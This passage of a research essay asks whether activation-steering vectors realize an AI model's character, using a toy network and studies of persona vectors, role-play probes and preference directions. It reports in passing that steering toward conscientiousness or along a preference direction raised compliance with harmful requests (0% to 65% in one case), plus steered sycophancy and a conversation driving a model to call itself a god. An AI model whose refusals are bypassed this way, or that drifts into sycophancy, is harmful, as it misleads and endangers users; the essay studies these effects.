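| No prompt, steering by 1 (x at 1.2, y at −0.6) | Yes | No | Prints "1.2" | Refusals missing |
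| No prompt, steering by 1.4 (x at 1.6, y at −0.6) | Yes | Yes | Prints "1.6" | Nothing missing |
| No prompt, steering by 5.8 (x at 6, y at −0.6) | No | No | Produces gibberish | Both missing or masked |

The test is better at ruling out candidates than at confirming one, because even the ability to write English contributes to every item on the list for kindness.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) shows why researchers should look for missing powers and extra ones separately. It tested vectors for five traits in a model that could search the web, run code or ask the user a question. All five mainly made the model more autonomous. The vector for persistence, for example, raised a measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but a measure of persistence by only 0.52. The small rise in persistence might count against the claim that the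 steered state realizes persistence, if it means that the model still gives up when a persistent one would carry on. The added autonomy does not count against that claim.

### Masks

Some extra powers interfere with the character's own. Philosophers say that something *masks* a disposition when it prevents the disposition from showing without removing it. Packing material, for instance, can keep a fragile glass from breaking when someone drops it.

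When x is 6 and y is −0.6, x and x + y are both above 1, so the toy network meets both of its conditions for kindness. One could therefore say that it has the power to comfort people, plus a power to produce gibberish that masks the first. Its state would then realize the character by a simple comparison of powers, although the network never comforts anyone.

We may be able to avoid this result because the network differs from the packed glass. If someone removes the packing, the glass is as fragile as before, but nobody can remove the gibberish from this network without lowering x or rewriting the rules. So it seems better to say that having x at 6 doesn't confer the power to comfort at all. The case would be different if x were 1.2 and a separate filter replaced every reply with an apology, because without the filter the network would comfort people again with x unchanged.

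Real models raise the same question. In gpt-oss-20b, safety reasoning sometimes overrode Zeng and colleagues' "evil" vector. They didn't test what happens without that reasoning, but if removing it led the model to give evil replies at the same projection, we could say that the vector had conferred the power and the reasoning had masked it.

Their tests of pairs of vectors are harder to interpret. Both traits became much weaker in 40 pairs, all of which combined two traits that Qwen3-8B shows only weakly without steering. Of the 48 pairs that combined such a trait with one the model shows by default, both traits stayed strong in 26 and only one did in 22. Steered traits therefore seem easier to disrupt than those the model already has. Measuring the projections in the failed pairs would help explain why. If the vectors had partly cancelled each other, the projections would be low, and we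 would expect the powers to be absent. If both projections were still high, then high projections would not be enough to produce the traits in that state, whether or not we call the failure masking.

### Recognizable character and shallow style

Loi proposes that, relative to a particular model, an activation profile or a low-dimensional region may "partly realize" the character that people recognize as Claude's. "Partly" allows for contributions from prompts, surrounding software and users.

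Loi doesn't use the subset account, but a subset theorist could interpret "partly" in two ways. The profile might confer only some of the character's powers. For example, raising x to 1.2 when y is −0.6 confers the power to comfort but not the power to refuse. Or the profile might contribute to every power without being enough for any of them. The powers comparison can detect the first case, but detecting the second would require varying the prompt and the rest of the state as well.

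The tests that Loi suggests come in stages:

1. People rate how Claude-like various replies are without knowing where the replies came from. The researchers set aside some raters, prompts, tasks and model versions for later checks.
2. The researchers see whether the activation profile predicts the ratings of unseen replies better than simpler facts do, such as vocabulary, length, sentiment or an explicit request to imitate Claude.
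3. They steer towards the profile and away from it, and see whether the ratings rise and fall on unfamiliar tasks.

Loi warns that the main risk is mistaking shallow style for character in what a vector produces. A vector might add favourite phrases, warmth and elaborate framing, but not when the model disagrees with someone, explains something technical or answers briefly. Claude, for example, is known for calling things "load-bearing". A parody can copy the word, but a model that imitated Claude more deeply would look for the point an argument depends on and identify it. Loi wants raters to judge whether the model does this. In the best case, steering would change what the model treats as important, how it evaluates and develops a user's contribution, and how it handles disagreement.

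These outcomes are close to a list of powers, so Loi's proposal is a good basis for the comparison. But human ratings are only as informative as the tasks, since raters can't tell from a set of recipes whether a model would stand firm in an argument. A practical obstacle is that the public can't access Claude's activations, and steering an open-weight model to imitate Claude would show only how the imitation works.

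Loi's warning is realistic, because steering can affect a model's style and its behaviour differently. *Persona Vectors in Games* steered Qwen2.5-7B towards altruism and forgiveness, then compared the model's statements with its choices. In the Dictator Game, where the model can give away any part of $100, steering towards altruism raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. This is good evidence that the vector conferred a power to share and not just a way of talking about sharing.

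In a game about trusting a partner after a betrayal, by contrast, steering toward forgiveness made the model's replies sound more forgiving to a language model judge but made its choices less forgiving. The model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent the partner a cautious sum of around $30. Its choices also became less forgiving in games about costly punishment and choosing a partner. On the powers comparison, this vector fails to confer forgiveness in those games, however high the judge rates the replies.

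Prompts can have the same weakness. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) prompted models to have particular traits, then gave them personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The prompted trait showed reliably in the questionnaire answers, but not in measures of sycophancy and risk-taking. A prompted model is therefore not always a safe standard for judging a steered one.

*Persona Non Grata* also found that the same persona could be safe or dangerous depending on whether researchers prompted the model or steered it. In one model, the direction for conscientiousness pointed away from the direction for refusing harmful requests. A model steered toward conscientiousness might sound organized and careful but be more willing to help with something harmful, so a list of powers for conscientiousness should include a test for that willingness.

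Zeng and colleagues' audit covers 53 traits, including some that matter in clinicians and teachers, but it covers them only thinly. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits responded to steering, 24 were already present, and one neither responded nor was already present. In both models, hyperbole was among the five traits that increased most, along with sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b and impoliteness in Qwen3-8B. Judges can easily spot such traits in a single reply. The audit scored each trait with questions designed to bring it out, so it shows that steering can make these traits appear in response to such questions, but not whether a steered model would, for example, be impolite in its decisions about other people's money.

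### Shallow roles and deeper personas

A list of powers also helps distinguish a model that plays a role from one that has taken on a character more deeply. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) draw on Chalmers's distinction between playing a role and realizing it, and try to make it measurable. They gave 15 historical personas, including Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light waves.

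The researchers made the model assert a claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In another test, the model had to answer a question that depended on the claim. They also used a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They scaled its readings so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

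| How the model got its persona | Shift towards "true" | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and outlook, then on the character's reflections about itself. The last row, for emergent misalignment, is only roughly comparable with the others because its figures come from different claims and its shift is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

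After training on 300 answers, the model answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character 98.4% of the time. It had the power to speak as Darwin but mostly lacked the power to defend his mistakes. It often retracted a claim while still speaking as the persona, so the retractions were not just lapses from the role. Prompting alone also produced the personas, with little change in what the model represented as true.

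If the character is Darwin, a model that gives up the ether at the first objection lacks one of his causal powers, but if the character is an assistant playing Darwin, giving up the ether may be just what we should expect. The corresponding test for an assistant's kindness is whether the assistant stays kind when a user claims the kindness is an act.

On the subset account, the probe has no special importance, because a shift in a model's representation of truth isn't one of Darwin's powers. But the shift might help explain those powers. Models trained on answers in character defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average, and 27% of claims with scores one standard deviation above it.

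Danilov and colleagues found another sign that role-play can be shallow. They steered Gemma-3-4B-IT along single features while it played a persona. Four features brought back the ordinary assistant, which then described what playing the persona would feel like, explained how someone should play it, commented enthusiastically, or listed further options. Three of these features worked even after the persona had replied. The assistant's ways of responding therefore remained available while the model played the role.

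None of these experiments steered a model with a direction for the persona and then challenged its beliefs. Until someone does, we can't say whether such a direction confers the powers of a deep persona or only those of a role.

### The same push in different contexts

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in what a model represents as true. They replayed a scripted conversation to Gemma 3 27B in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For yes-or-no questions about chakras, the order of correct and incorrect answers along a direction for factuality reversed, so that false answers lay further towards the "factual" end than true ones. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general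 science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

Science-fiction stories had much less effect. A prompt to be Darwin also makes the pretence obvious, which may help explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found so little change. But the two studies used different models and questions, and Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations.

Their steering experiment is more relevant to comparing causal powers. They found a direction that predicted, just before the model answered, whether it would say yes. With no prior conversation, adding this direction pushed the model towards yes. After the conversation about chakras, adding it pushed the model towards no on questions about chakras. A conversation about the model's consciousness did not cause this reversal. The direction predicted a type of answer, not a persona, but the result shows that a vector can confer opposite powers at different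 points in a conversation.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction whose effects vary in a more orderly way. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose, and worked out how strongly it preferred each task. They then found a direction in the activations that predicted these preferences. To steer a choice, they added the direction at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. In the default assistant, this moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 1% to 99%, depending on which way they steered.

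The same vector worked under six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. On average, it raised the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%. It could make the sadist choose a helpful task, which counts against the idea that it only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

When the model wrote freely, however, the results depended on the persona. Steering appeared to make the sadist more evil and a contrarian more contrarian, but it didn't make the default assistant measurably more evil. Stronger steering did raise the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, a causal power that could easily go undetected in a score for evil.

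Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B. In a version of that model that Gilg and colleagues trained to be a sadist, the default assistant's direction barely correlated with the sadist's preferences (−0.10, compared with 0.94 for the assistant's own preferences). In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a direction from the ordinary model helped predict the preferences of 11 versions with trained-in characters. So a direction that works across prompted personas may still fail when training has changed the character more deeply.

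Part of the variation may come from changes in the relevant direction itself, like those that *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found between personas. The direction may also differ between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracted a direction for the assistant in different languages. The average cosine similarity to the English direction was 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text, but 0.713 for those with little.

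A line of algebra shows how this could weaken steering. Suppose v is the English direction and u is the one for another language, both of length one. Adding αv changes the projection onto u by

α(v · u)

With a similarity of 0.713, adding 1 along v raises the projection onto u by only about 0.71. In the toy network, a push along v with the same proportional shortfall would raise x from 0.2 to 0.91, which is still too low to produce comforting behaviour. The rest of the push goes in other directions and might have other effects. These similarities are only geometric, though, and don't show how steering would change behaviour in those languages.

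### A fixed set of powers or a changing one

A subset theorist could say that a direction always confers the same conditional powers. Pressing a car's accelerator moves the car forward in drive and backward in reverse. The pedal has the same power in both gears, which is to drive the wheels harder, and the gear determines which way they turn. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues' vector may always make the model value something more highly, with the persona determining what the model then does.

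Treating the powers as conditional on the active persona is a good answer to the charge that they are unstable, but it makes the direction a worse candidate for realizing a character. On Shoemaker's version of the account, the power to comfort people *if the active persona is kind* is not the same as the power to comfort people. A vector that makes a kind persona kinder but a cruel persona crueller therefore doesn't by itself realize kindness, even in the kind persona.

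The subset theorist could instead make the conditions part of the realizer. For the toy network with x at 1.2, the only condition to add is that y is at least −0.2. For a real model, the conditions might include the active persona, the language and everything earlier in the conversation that affects what the direction does. A realizer that includes them could confer a fixed set of powers. But if a kind persona has to be active before the projection confers kindness, whatever makes that persona active may be most of what realizes the kindness.

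Jessica Wilson's comparison of token powers avoids long lists of conditions because it is limited to what the projection contributes on a particular occasion. The projection could then help to realize kindness in one conversation and cruelty in another. That isn't contradictory, but researchers can then say only that having a certain projection realized kindness in the conversations they tested, not that a direction realizes kindness in general.

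To find out which answer fits a given direction, researchers could set the projection to the same value under several personas, in several languages and at several points in a conversation, and test for every power on the list each time. Getting the same powers every time would suggest that the set is fixed. If the powers varied, a rule that predicted them in new contexts would support the view that they have conditions. If nobody could find such a rule, as nobody yet has for the reversal after the conversation about chakras, only the claims about particular occasions would remain.
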